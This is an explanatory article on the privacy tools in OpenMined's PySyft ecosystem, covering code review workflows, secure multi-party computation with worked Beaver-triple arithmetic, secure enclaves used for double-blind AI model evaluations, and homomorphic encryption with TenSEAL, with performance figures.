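# Cryptographic and differential privacy tools in OpenMined's PySyft ecosystem

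## PySyft and the privacy problems its tools address

PySyft is an open-source Python library for computing on data that stays on someone else's machine. OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, develops it. Its developers have built several privacy technologies into PySyft or published them alongside it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Differential privacy (DP) puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Recent versions of PySyft depend mostly on manual review, in which the party that holds the data reads an outsider's program and decides whether to run it.

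In the basic case, a hospital holds birth records that it may not release, and a university researcher wants to know the average weight of newborns in the city. The hospital is the data owner, and the researcher is the data scientist. If the hospital sends a copy of its records, it loses control over how they are used. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem. Deleting the names gives limited protection, since other details in a record can often identify the patient. Giving the records to a trusted intermediary adds another organisation that can misuse them and that somebody has to oversee.

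### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and their co-authors use "structured transparency" to mean any arrangement that enforces chosen rules about who may learn what information, when, and what they may do with it. They divide the problem into five parts.

Input privacy means that a party can process information without seeing it. With the right tools, a cloud company could calculate the hospital's average without reading any individual weight. Output privacy means that the person who receives the answer cannot work backwards from it to the records. Input verification lets the researcher check where the data came from, or some property of it, such as whether an earlier experiment used the same records. Output verification lets the researcher confirm that the hospital ran the requested calculation and took no shortcut. Flow governance determines who can change the rules, and a hospital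 might share that power with a research funder or a patients' group.

MPC, HE and secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor, explained below) provide input privacy, while DP provides output privacy. Even strong encryption does not provide output privacy, because the results of a computation can reveal an individual's data. Suppose the hospital's computation is perfectly encrypted from start to finish. The researcher asks for the mean weight of the 20 babies born in one week and gets 3,400 grams. A second query leaves out one baby, whose mother the researcher happens to know, and the mean of the other 19 is 3,350 grams. The researcher can then calculate that the missing baby weighed 20 × 3,400 − 19 × 3,350 = 4,350 grams, without breaking the encryption.

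Ryffel, Trask and colleagues (2018) warned in *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning*, the first full description of PySyft, that attackers can also extract sensitive information from a trained model, even if its training was secure. They therefore included differential privacy (DP) in the framework alongside secure multi-party computation (MPC).

### Threat models

A protocol's security claims depend on how its designers expect participants to behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but keeps all the messages it receives and tries to learn what it can from them. A malicious party breaks the rules, for example by altering values partway through, running a different program or quitting early, either to learn more or to spoil the result. Protecting against malicious parties takes more work because each participant needs a way to detect cheating by the others.

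Suppose two hospitals pool their birth records through MPC. A protocol that is secure only against honest-but-curious parties keeps the records hidden as long as both hospitals run the software as written. Even a protocol that withstands malicious parties will compute on birth weights that one hospital has made up, so verifying inputs is a separate problem. Some three-party protocols also fail if two of the participants collude.

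The 2018 version of PySyft belonged in the weaker class because, according to Ryffel and colleagues, it had no mechanism to ensure that every player behaved honestly. They proposed adding authentication codes to the shared values as a later improvement.

### From tensor chains to reviewed code

That version was built on PyTorch, a deep-learning library whose basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers. PySyft attached a chain of objects to each PyTorch tensor. A command such as addition went first to the tensor and then down the chain, where each link could change what the command did. One type of link carried out the ordinary PyTorch operation. Another type was a pointer, used when the data scientist called `send()` to move the tensor and its chain to a remote machine. An empty tensor stayed behind and recorded who held the data and where. For MPC, one link converted decimals to integers,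 as the SPDZ protocol requires, and a list of pointers tracked the secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that reveal a value only when combined.

Ryffel and colleagues trained a small neural network for ten passes through the Boston Housing data, a standard table of house prices. Training took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch and 10.1 seconds in PySyft, about 46 times as long. The PySyft run used no MPC and no network, since its "virtual workers" were all on one machine. The overhead came from the framework itself, which its developers had written purely in Python and not yet tuned for speed. Training took 14.6 seconds when the workers were connected through web sockets, and 15.3 seconds with virtual workers and DP. The paper reports no training time for MPC.

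Syft 0.5 made pointers central to its design. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) describes how a data scientist could hold a pointer to almost any Python object on the data owner's machine and work with it as if it were local. Each operation was sent as a message to the owner's machine, which checked that the function was on a list of permitted ones, ran it, put the result in a store under the owner's control and returned a new pointer. To see an actual value, the data scientist had to send a request, which the owner answered by hand or through an automatic rule. Duet, the two-party version, used a server run by OpenMined to set up a direct connection between the two machines.

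Most of the privacy techniques in that release came from companion libraries. SyMPC supplied secure multi-party computation, TenSEAL supplied homomorphic encryption, and PyDP wrapped Google's differential privacy code for Python. Facebook's Opacus trained PyTorch models with differential privacy, and another package let two parties find the records they had in common. The libraries varied widely in maturity. Hall and colleagues described SyMPC as relatively young, limited to basic arithmetic and unable to run without Syft.

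In Syft 0.5, the data owner decided whether to release a result after the operations had already run. In later versions, the data scientist submits a whole program, and the owner reads it and decides whether it can run on the real data. OpenMined's announcement of version 0.9 presents this as a move beyond PySyft's earlier focus on federated learning, in which each site trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the model's parameters. The change had begun by version 0.8.6, however. The instructions for that version, in OpenMined's *Perform data science on data that remains in someone else's server*, list tutorials on submitting, reviewing and approving code.

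OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* describes how a data owner sets up a Datasite, a server for non-public data, and uploads each dataset as both real data, which stays private, and mock data. The mock data has the same structure but fake values, and is useful only for writing and testing code. In the tutorial, the mock version of a table of breast-cancer measurements contains random numbers in the same number of rows and columns. An owner with stricter needs can also keep the server where outsiders write their code physically disconnected from the one that runs it.

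This suits the hospital, which already holds the records and so loses nothing by running the program on unencrypted data on its own machine. The researcher never gets a copy. But output privacy now depends on the reviewer, who can stop the attack on the newborn's weight only by noticing that the second program leaves out one baby. Reviewed code also falls short when a computation needs secret data from two organisations, because whichever one runs the program sees the other's data. They need MPC, HE or an enclave instead.

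### PySyft in late 2026

The current tool for new users is syft-client. The *Syft-client* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes a system that sends jobs through organisations' existing cloud storage, with Google Drive currently supported. The data owner approves a collaborator and creates a dataset with a mock file and a private file. The data scientist submits a Python script, and the owner approves it, runs it and shares the output. The example script on the page only counts the characters in the private file.

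syft-client's components handle datasets, jobs, permissions, background services and notebook display. None of them is an MPC, HE or DP library. By June 2026 the text of OpenMined's listing for the main `syft` package matched that of syft-client, so the name PySyft now appears to refer to syft-client. TenSEAL and the record-matching package remain available as separate downloads on PyPI. A job is ordinary Python, so a data scientist could write one that calls a DP library if the owner installs it, but the workflow does not require this. According to the page, jobs run in sandboxed Python virtual environments. A virtual environment by itself only keeps one program's packages separate from another's and does not block access to files or the network, so the owner's review of the code is more important.

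SyftBox, a related OpenMined project, is a protocol for running computations across datasets in many places without centralizing them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *SyftBox* page, the current code is a rewrite of an earlier Python version, and the documentation may be out of date.

It is harder to establish how much of this reaches real use. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Twitter, Microsoft, Reddit and the US Census Bureau among the organisation's partners in pilots and other work, and the United Nations among the bodies with which it has published research. The article does not say which technique each project used, so it is unclear whether the work with the United Nations involved cryptography or only code review.

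In *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (September 2026), Süwer, Klemm and colleagues assessed 14 federated-learning frameworks against five needs of hospital research. They judged that PySyft fully met one, auditable privacy and security controls, and partly met three, including traceable approvals and reusable workflows. It did not meet the fifth, bringing different hospitals' data into a common format. These scores deserve some caution because the team relied on published descriptions and was introducing a rival system. They also cite a review of 612 federated-learning studies in which only 5.2% related to clinical practice, which suggests that PySyft is not alone in having a gap between demonstration and use.

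### Secure enclaves and the evaluation pilots

OpenMined's best-documented recent work concerns testing AI models when the developer and the evaluator both have information to protect. The developer does not want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the evaluator does not want the developer to see the test questions, because they could end up in training data and inflate later scores. Code review alone cannot solve this, for the reason given above, so OpenMined turned to secure enclaves.

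*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Before sending any data, outsiders compare this fingerprint with the one they expect, a check known as attestation. A cloud provider and a chip maker working together could defeat the protection, and so could a flaw in the software inside the enclave.

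Two parties can share an enclave if both check the fingerprint and approve the code, but the code may be a trade secret. In the report's solution, each side can redact parts of its program, and the syft-restrict tool checks that the hidden lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined first tried the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used public stand-ins for real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which is old and open, and the data was five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The enclave combined an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip on Microsoft's cloud. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files,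 computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

The pilots of August 2026 used real confidential material. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model, and the software to run it. For the first evaluation, MLCommons, an industry body that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had processed, from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, written to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. PySyft managed the submission and approval of code, and the enclave ran on Google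 Cloud with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU.

By OpenMined's account, the two evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report afterwards, and nobody published a safety score. The pilots therefore demonstrate a method without giving the public any information about the model's safety.

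Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write for Google DeepMind that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report shows that relying on this claim still requires trusting Google. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components proved too much work, so the enclave included some proprietary Google code that outsiders could not inspect or check against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The design also calls for operating software that any outsider can rebuild from source to confirm the fingerprint, but outsiders cannot rebuild Google's versions because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

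Enclave users normally have to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not conspire. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and the evaluators were hiding their prompts from it. The result still has value because Google would have had to subvert its own published security system to read the prompts, which is much harder than reading the logs of an ordinary online service. But an evaluator who seriously distrusted Google would want the enclave on another company's cloud, with independent attestation and code the evaluator could check.

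Users have to trust the hardware wherever the enclave runs. The lowest layers of a processor's software are closed, so users must rely on the manufacturer's claims about them. Researchers have also broken enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes a similar scheme for AI safety tests, lists side channels (clues such as timing that reveal what a chip is doing), active attacks and memory aliasing, where two addresses refer to the same piece of memory. Attestation lets a user refuse a machine whose software has a known flaw, but it doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

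## Secure multi-party computation with SPDZ and SyMPC

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) protects data without a trusted chip by splitting every number between parties who must not pool their pieces. PySyft's MPC tools start from additive secret sharing, which works with remainders after division by a fixed number Q. To share a secret x, its owner draws a random number for every party but one, then picks the last number so that the shares add up to a number with remainder x. OpenMined's *What is Secure Multi-Party Computation?* uses a 24-digit Q, but Q = 101 is enough to follow the arithmetic by hand.

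Suppose hospital A holds x = 7 and hospital B holds y = 5. Hospital A draws 60 at random, keeps it and sends 48 to hospital B, because 60 + 48 = 108, which equals 7 modulo 101. Even with unlimited computing power, hospital B cannot learn anything about x from the 48, since every secret from 0 to 100 is consistent with some value of A's share. Hospital B splits its 5 in the same way, keeping 73 and sending 33.

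Adding the two secrets takes no communication. Hospital A adds its shares and gets 60 + 33 = 93, and hospital B gets 48 + 73 = 121, or 20 after subtracting 101. These are shares of the answer, since 93 + 20 = 113, or 12 after subtracting 101. Multiplying a secret by a public number also takes no communication, because each hospital multiplies its own share by that number.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

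The product of two secrets is harder. Expanding (60 + 48) × (33 + 73) gives terms such as 60 × 73, which needs one share from each hospital. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple of numbers prepared in advance: random a and b, and their product c = ab. Each hospital holds a share of all three and knows none of them. Take a = 3, b = 9 and c = 27:

| Value | Hospital A's share | Hospital B's share |
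|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 60 | 48 |
| y = 5 | 33 | 73 |
| a = 3 | 20 | 84 |
| b = 9 | 70 | 40 |
| c = 27 | 55 | 73 |

The hospitals subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, exchange the results and add them up. This reveals e = x − a = 4 to both. They do the same for d = y − b = −4. Since x = a + e and y = b + d, the product is

xy = (a + e)(b + d) = c + eb + da + ed.

Both hospitals know e and d, so each term on the right is either public or a secret times a public number. Hospital A computes 55 + 4 × 70 − 4 × 20 − 16 = 239, which is 37 modulo 101. The −16 is ed, which only one hospital adds. Hospital B computes 73 + 4 × 40 − 4 × 84 = −103, which is 99 modulo 101. The sum 37 + 99 = 136 is 35 modulo 101, the product of 7 and 5.

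Revealing e is safe because a is random, which makes e = 4 equally likely whatever x is. The hospitals can use each triple only once, because if they masked two secrets with the same a, the difference between the two revealed numbers would be the difference between the secrets. A neural network therefore uses up triples quickly, although one triple of random matrices is enough for a whole matrix multiplication.

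### Decimals and comparisons

PySyft uses fixed-precision encoding to convert decimals to whole numbers. With four decimal places, it stores 3.5 as 35,000. Numbers in the upper half of the range up to Q represent negative numbers. Encoded numbers can be added directly, but the product of two encoded numbers must be divided by the scaling factor. With three decimal places, 1.5 × 2.25 becomes 1,500 × 2,250 = 3,375,000, which is divided by 1,000 to give 3,375, the code for 3.375. Without this step, repeated multiplication would soon produce numbers too large for the range.

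The parties cannot simply divide their shares. If they hold 60 and 61 as shares of 20 (with Q = 101) and want to divide by 10, rounding down gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12 instead of 2. This happens because the original shares add up to more than Q. With two parties, a common fix is for one to subtract its share from Q, divide, and subtract the result from Q again. Here 101 − 61 = 40, 40 ÷ 10 = 4 and 101 − 4 = 97, and 6 + 97 = 103, which is 2 modulo 101. The result can be off by one in the last place, and unless the secret is small compared with Q, it is in rare cases far off.

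Comparisons need even more communication. Most neural networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Computing it requires finding a number's sign, which no single share reveals. If Hospital A's share is 60, a second share of 48 gives 7, but a second share of 30 gives 90, which stands for −11. Older protocols find the sign through a long exchange of messages. *AriaNN* (Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2020) reports 11 rounds of communication for ReLU in SecureNN, a protocol PySyft also used, and typically 10 in another called Falcon. At 70 milliseconds per round, ten rounds add 0.7 seconds for each ReLU layer. The 2018 version of PySyft avoided the problem by replacing ReLU with a sigmoid, a smooth curve, approximated using only additions and multiplications.

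AriaNN, which builds on PySyft, uses function secret sharing to cut the comparison to one round of communication. A third party prepares a random mask α and splits the function "is this number at most α?" into two keys, one for each party. The parties add the mask to their secret y and reveal only y + α. Each then applies its key to that public number, and the two outputs are shares of 1 if y is at most zero and of 0 otherwise. One multiplication completes the ReLU. The comparison gives the wrong answer when y + α overflows the number range, which happens less than once in a million comparisons. The method also needs a lot of key material. By the formula in *AriaNN*, a key for one comparison of 32-bit numbers takes up roughly 770 bytes, and a large network needs millions of comparisons.

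### SPDZ as published and as PySyft implemented it

SPDZ takes its name from the initials of Smart, Pastro, Damgård and Zakarias, who published it in 2012. It extends Beaver's method in two ways. The parties generate the triples jointly, using homomorphic encryption, so that nobody ever knows a or b. They also attach an authentication code to every shared value. The code is the value multiplied by a secret key k, and the parties hold only shares of both k and the code. To hide adding 1 to its share of x, a party would have to add k to its share of the code, and its chance of guessing k is about one in Q. If it guesses wrong, the others detect the mismatch and stop. This works even if all but one of the parties cheat, though the honest party cannot force the computation to finish.

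PySyft implemented SPDZ's arithmetic without its protections. The 2018 version by Ryffel and colleagues had no authentication codes, and in later versions a separate worker called the crypto provider generated the multiplication triples and distributed the shares. This is much faster than generating the triples jointly, but it is a security risk because the provider knows all of them.

If the provider colludes with hospital B, they can compute x = 4 + 3 = 7, because hospital B must see e = 4 to do the multiplication and the provider knows that a = 3. The same method recovers both inputs of every multiplication, which in an encrypted neural network include the patient's data, the model's weights and the values passed between layers. Adding more parties does not prevent this. When one of ten hospitals shares a secret additively among them all, the other nine can normally collude without learning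 it, but if the provider leaks its triples, any one of the nine can recover it.

A provider can also do harm alone. If it supplies c = 28 instead of 27, the hospitals get 36 for 7 × 5 and cannot detect the error without further checks. AriaNN's keys also come from a trusted dealer, and Ryffel and colleagues suggest that the parties open a random sample and check that it is correct. That catches faulty material, but it cannot show that the dealer has kept no copy. Their security argument assumes that the dealer colludes with nobody, and they expect an institution that cares about its reputation to act as dealer. *Private Deep Learning with MPC* (Dahl, 2017), a tutorial by a later co-author of the first PySyft paper, also begins with three parties who do not collude.

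### CrypTen and SyMPC

OpenMined also tried using CrypTen, Facebook's library for running PyTorch models under MPC, as an engine for PySyft. *CrypTen Integration into PySyft* explains how the two worked together. PySyft sent every party the same function and the information needed to find the others, then collected the results. During the computation, the parties communicated only through CrypTen. PySyft also let users search for data and models on remote machines by tag, which CrypTen could not do.

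Running someone else's function on a hospital's machine is a security risk, and OpenMined offered two ways to address it. A Plan was a recorded list of permitted operations. This was safer but clumsy, because a loop that ran five times was recorded five times. A Jail sent the source code itself to a restricted environment. OpenMined also timed CrypTen with and without PySyft, but the PySyft runs had two parties and the others only one, so the difference in times is a poor measure of PySyft's overhead.

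SyMPC, OpenMined's own MPC library, dates from November 2020. It took part of its design from CrypTen and relied on Syft to carry messages between the parties. It used triples for ordinary and matrix multiplication, and Hall and colleagues assumed that the node orchestrating the computation would supply them. If the data scientist runs that node, they know every mask and need only the revealed values e and d, which any party could pass on, to recover data they should not see.

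The project's page, OpenMined's *SyMPC* (2020), lists four protocols. ABY3 and Falcon work with exactly three parties and have versions for honest-but-curious and for malicious participants. Function secret sharing works with two parties and SPDZ with two or more, but both protect only against honest-but-curious participants. SyMPC's version of SPDZ therefore still lacked the protection against cheating that its inventors designed it to provide. Users who wanted that protection had to choose ABY3 or Falcon, which are vulnerable to collusion.

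SyMPC never left the prototype stage, and its page carries a warning against using it in production. By July 2025 OpenMined had not formally archived the repository, which had received a change on 20 June but had 188 open issues. SyMPC has no role in syft-client.

### What encrypted computation cost

OpenMined's demonstrations all ran on versions of PySyft that it had declared deprecated by November 2021. OpenMined's *Encrypted Deep Learning Classification with PyTorch & PySyft* reports the most favourable result. A small two-layer network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of test images, in about 33 milliseconds per image with about 98% accuracy. Both the images and the model were secret-shared. But all the parties were simulated on one laptop, so the timing doesn't include network delays. The code also processed 200 images at a time, so the 33 milliseconds appear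 to be an average over a batch, and a user with one image would probably wait longer.

In OpenMined's *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft*, two workers trained a three-layer network on 640 MNIST images and reached 95% accuracy after 20 passes. Encrypted training took 3.2 seconds per batch of 64 images, about 246 times as long as the 13 milliseconds in plain PyTorch. At that speed, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take 50 minutes. Replacing ReLU, which requires comparisons, with a squaring function reduced the time per batch to 1.2 seconds, so comparisons accounted for more than half of the time. OpenMined also had to change the loss function, because the usual one needs logarithms and exponentials.

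Larger networks require further approximations. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and requires an inverse square root. Ryffel and colleagues trained the network to tell ants from bees, using either exact or approximate normalisation. Accuracy was 93.6% with exact normalisation, 89.2% with their best approximation, and 60.1% when they used equally few steps but started each estimate from scratch.

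Using a trained ResNet-18 is easier than training one, but it was still slow in OpenMined's *Encrypted Inference using ResNet-18* (September 2020). Labelling two encrypted pictures of ants and bees took 313 seconds in the run shown, though the accompanying text gives about 400 seconds. The parties were again simulated, and OpenMined expected the time to roughly double if they ran as separate processes. The computation used function secret sharing, and OpenMined suggested rewriting the code in Rust, which is faster than Python. OpenMined later implemented function secret sharing for AriaNN in *Sycret*, a Rust library that it also describes as not ready for production.

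AriaNN's optimised version was much faster, taking about 20 seconds per image for the same network and task on 16-core machines, and 24 seconds with a 70-millisecond delay between the parties. Preparing the keys took another 10 seconds, and the parties exchanged 148 megabytes. The delay had little effect, which suggests that function secret sharing had largely solved the problem of too many rounds and that computation now took most of the time. Graphics chips only reduced the 20 seconds to 14, partly because the keys filled their memory.

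*A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (Haralampieva, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach, 2020) is the best outside check on PySyft. It compares PySyft with CrypTen, TF-Trusted (which uses an Intel enclave) and HE-Transformer (which uses homomorphic encryption) on the same networks. Each result is the average of 20 runs classifying a single image. The table gives the results for a three-layer MNIST network and a deeper one that detects malaria in images of blood cells.

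| Framework | MNIST, seconds | MNIST, MB sent | Malaria, seconds | Malaria, MB sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, no encryption | 0.0002 | – | 0.0011 | – |
| PySyft | 0.5 | 5.71 | 8.26 | 38.56 |
| CrypTen | 0.043 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 8.29 |
| TF-Trusted | 0.14 | – | 0.14 | – |
| HE-Transformer | 15.4 | 1,172 | 549 | 56,704 |

No framework lost accuracy compared with the same model unencrypted. But PySyft took about 7,500 times as long as plain PyTorch on the malaria network, and 33 times as long as CrypTen. PySyft and CrypTen both used secret sharing with a trusted source of triples, so most of PySyft's slowness was probably not inherent in MPC. Haralampieva and colleagues blame the way PySyft packed and sent its messages. Relying on a conference talk, they attribute CrypTen's lower traffic to garbled circuits, a different MPC technique. That explanation looks doubtful, because Knott, Venkataraman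 and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material for CrypTen*, describe only two kinds of secret sharing, one for arithmetic and one for individual bits. The enclave's time hardly changed with the size of the network, because the enclave computes on unencrypted data inside the chip. It ran on a different machine from the others, so small differences in the table mean little.

### PriMIA and medical images

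PriMIA applied PySyft's MPC tools to medical imaging. *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (2020) introduces it as an extension of PySyft and of PyGrid, OpenMined's platform for connecting machines. PriMIA's developers trained a chest X-ray classifier on a public dataset, then tested it on two clinical datasets and compared it with human experts.

The system used MPC in two places, the second much more demanding than the first. After each round of federated training, the hospitals combined their copies of the model through secure aggregation, which reveals the average but not any single hospital's contribution. Averaging needs only additions and multiplication by public weights, so in principle the parties can do it on shares without any triples. After training, a hospital could have a new X-ray classified remotely without showing it to the model's owner or seeing the model, and only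 the hospital could decrypt the result. This classification requires running the whole network under MPC, including all its multiplications and comparisons.

Secure aggregation doesn't fully protect each hospital's data, because the participants still see the combined model. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's. Even with many hospitals, the trained model can leak information about its training data, so PriMIA also offered differentially private training, which adds random noise during learning. *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (2021) reports that the model classified X-rays about as well as models trained locally without these protections.

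AriaNN's design for federated learning closes part of the gap by keeping the model secret-shared throughout training. According to *FuSeFL* (2025), each client trains jointly with the server, and one client then collects and averages the others' shares. The hospitals never see the intermediate models, but they must do all their training under MPC, a slow process that PriMIA avoided.

Newer software has not removed the overhead. Skuta (2025), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, a thesis at TU Wien, tested MPC on face verification and on predicting the energy use of industrial robots. Both became significantly slower, especially face verification, which needs a larger model. Models designed for devices with little computing power performed much better, so a hospital that wants encrypted predictions would benefit from starting with the smallest network that is accurate enough.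 Skuta also measured the effects of network delay and lost data packets, neither of which affected OpenMined's simulated parties.

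## Homomorphic encryption with TenSEAL

Secret sharing protects data only while the parties do not pool their shares. Homomorphic encryption (HE) needs just one computing party, because the client keeps the only decryption key and the server works on ciphertexts it cannot read. TenSEAL is OpenMined's library for HE. OpenMined's *Homomorphic Encryption in PySyft with SEAL and PyTorch* describes the main use, in which a company will not hand out its valuable model and a user wants a prediction without revealing the input.

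Suppose a hospital wants such a company to classify a scan. The hospital generates a secret key and several public keys, turns the scan into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and sends it to the company with the public keys. The company runs its model on the ciphertext, while the model's weights stay unencrypted on its own server. The result is another ciphertext, which only the hospital can decrypt. The exchange takes one message each way and needs no trusted dealer, but the server must do far more computation.

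### How CKKS works

For neural networks, TenSEAL uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. Real CKKS ciphertexts consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but single numbers can illustrate the idea, although they provide no security.

For example, a client might use a secret key s = 3, a modulus of 100,000 and a scale of 100. To encrypt 1.5, the client multiplies it by the scale to get 150, adds a little random noise, say 1, and draws a random number a = 41,237. It then computes b = 151 − 41,237 × 3 = −123,560, which is 76,440 modulo 100,000. The ciphertext is the pair (b, a). To decrypt it, the client computes b + a × s = 76,440 + 123,711 = 200,151, which is 151 modulo 100,000, and divides by the scale to get 1.51.

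The noise makes the encryption secure, because without it anyone who knew one message could solve the equation for s. In exact schemes, decryption rounds the noise away. CKKS leaves it in the answer and treats it like a rounding error, which is small because the scales used in practice are in the millions or more. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) explains that leaving the noise in slows its growth and so allows longer computations.

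The server adds two ciphertexts by adding their parts. Multiplication is harder, because

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (b₁a₂ + a₁b₂)s + a₁a₂s².

The product has three parts instead of two, and further multiplications would add more. Relinearisation reduces it to two, using a public key in which the client has hidden s². Microsoft (2016) gives the general rule that multiplying ciphertexts of M and N parts produces a ciphertext of M + N − 1 parts.

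Multiplication also multiplies the scales. If the second number is 2.0, encrypted with noise of −1, the product is 151 × 199 = 30,049 at a scale of 10,000, or about 3.005. Rescaling divides the ciphertext by 100, which restores the original scale and leaves roughly 300. But it also divides the modulus by 100, to 1,000, so the starting modulus was big enough for only one multiplication. If the server multiplies by 2.0 again, the product is about 60,000, which exceeds the new modulus, and the client decrypts a meaningless value.

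In practice, the modulus is a product of primes, and each rescaling removes one of them. The example on TenSEAL's PyPI page uses primes of 60, 40, 40 and 60 bits and a scale of 2⁴⁰. The two 40-bit primes allow two successive multiplications. One 60-bit prime leaves room for the result, and the other is reserved for operations such as relinearisation.

Adding more primes weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also get longer. For 128-bit security, *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026) reports that polynomials with N = 4,096 coefficients allow a modulus of 109 bits, and N = 8,192 allows 218. In that study's tests of a related scheme, average encryption time rose from 24 milliseconds at the smaller setting to 56 at the larger. Bootstrapping, a computationally intensive procedure that refreshes ciphertexts so they can be multiplied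 further, would remove the limit on multiplications, but *SoK* (2021), a survey of HE compilers, reports that the library underneath TenSEAL did not offer it.

Long polynomials let one ciphertext hold many numbers. A ciphertext with N coefficients has N/2 slots, one number per slot, and one operation acts on all the slots at once. With N = 8,192, TenSEAL takes about 4.4 milliseconds to multiply two encrypted vectors, whether they have 256 entries or 4,096. Vectors with 8,192 entries need two ciphertexts each, so multiplying them takes twice as long.

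Slots cannot interact directly, so the server uses rotations to add up the numbers within a ciphertext. To sum four slots, it rotates a copy by two places and adds it to the original, then rotates a copy of the result by one place and adds again. Rotations need their own public keys, called Galois keys, but do not use up any of the modulus.

### TenSEAL and Microsoft SEAL

Microsoft SEAL, the C++ library that performs the encryption, supports the CKKS scheme for real numbers and the BFV and BGV schemes for exact integer arithmetic. TenSEAL adds a Python interface and operations on tensors. Its context generates and stores the keys, controls how many processor threads run in parallel, and can relinearise and rescale automatically (Benaissa, Retiat et al., 2021). The client has to remove the secret key from the context before sending a copy to the server.

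CKKSVector packs a list of real numbers into one ciphertext, and BFVVector holds integers. CKKSTensor spreads an array over many ciphertexts and can use each one's slots for a batch of inputs. The array is easier to rearrange because the server can reorder whole ciphertexts without changing their contents, but a single input leaves most of the slots empty.

TenSEAL and SEAL are both still maintained. TenSEAL is at version 0.3.18, with prebuilt packages for Python 3.11 to 3.14. However, its Docker images date from 2021, and one of its two build systems is broken. SEAL reached version 4.4.5 on 14 September 2026. TenSEAL's packages include their own copy of SEAL, so most TenSEAL users get a SEAL fix only when OpenMined publishes a new build.

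### An encrypted digit classifier

Benaissa and colleagues tested TenSEAL on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits also used in PySyft's MPC demonstrations. They used N = 8,192, which gives 4,096 slots, and a 21-bit scale. They allowed for six successive multiplications, which use 126 bits of the 206-bit modulus.

The network begins with a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each kernel is 7 × 7 pixels and moves 3 pixels at a time, so it has 8 × 8 = 64 positions on a 28 × 28 image. Before encrypting, the client copies out the patch of 49 pixels under each position. These patches overlap, so the image's 784 pixels become 64 × 49 = 3,136 numbers, which still fit in one ciphertext.

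The client stores the first pixel of every window, then the second pixel of every window, and so on. The server lines up a copy of the kernel in the same order, multiplies all the slots at once, and adds up the products for each window with six rotations. The client has to know the kernel's size and step to prepare the image, so the company reveals those parts of its design.

Four kernels produce 4 × 64 = 256 numbers. The server squares them, applies a linear layer with 64 outputs, squares the results, and applies a second linear layer with ten outputs, one for each digit. To compute a linear layer, it multiplies rotated copies of the encrypted vector by diagonals of the weight matrix and adds the products. Each linear layer uses only one level of multiplication but many rotations.

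| Step | 8 virtual CPUs, ms | 16 virtual CPUs, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | 940 | 921 |
| Convolution | 237 | 238 |
| First linear layer | 1,085 | 575 |
| Second linear layer | 121 | 70 |
| Full forward step | 1,456 | 887 |

Accuracy was 97.4% on encrypted images and 97.7% on plain ones. The paper's main claim of less than a second per image holds only on the larger machine, and the time for the forward step excludes key generation. A client can reuse its keys, but the first query would take about 1.8 seconds even on 16 CPUs, before any network delay. The extra processors sped up the linear layers, whose many rotations can run in parallel, but not the convolution.

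The encrypted input and output totalled 427 KB of traffic per image. This excludes the Galois and relinearisation keys, which are much larger than a ciphertext, though the client sends them only once.

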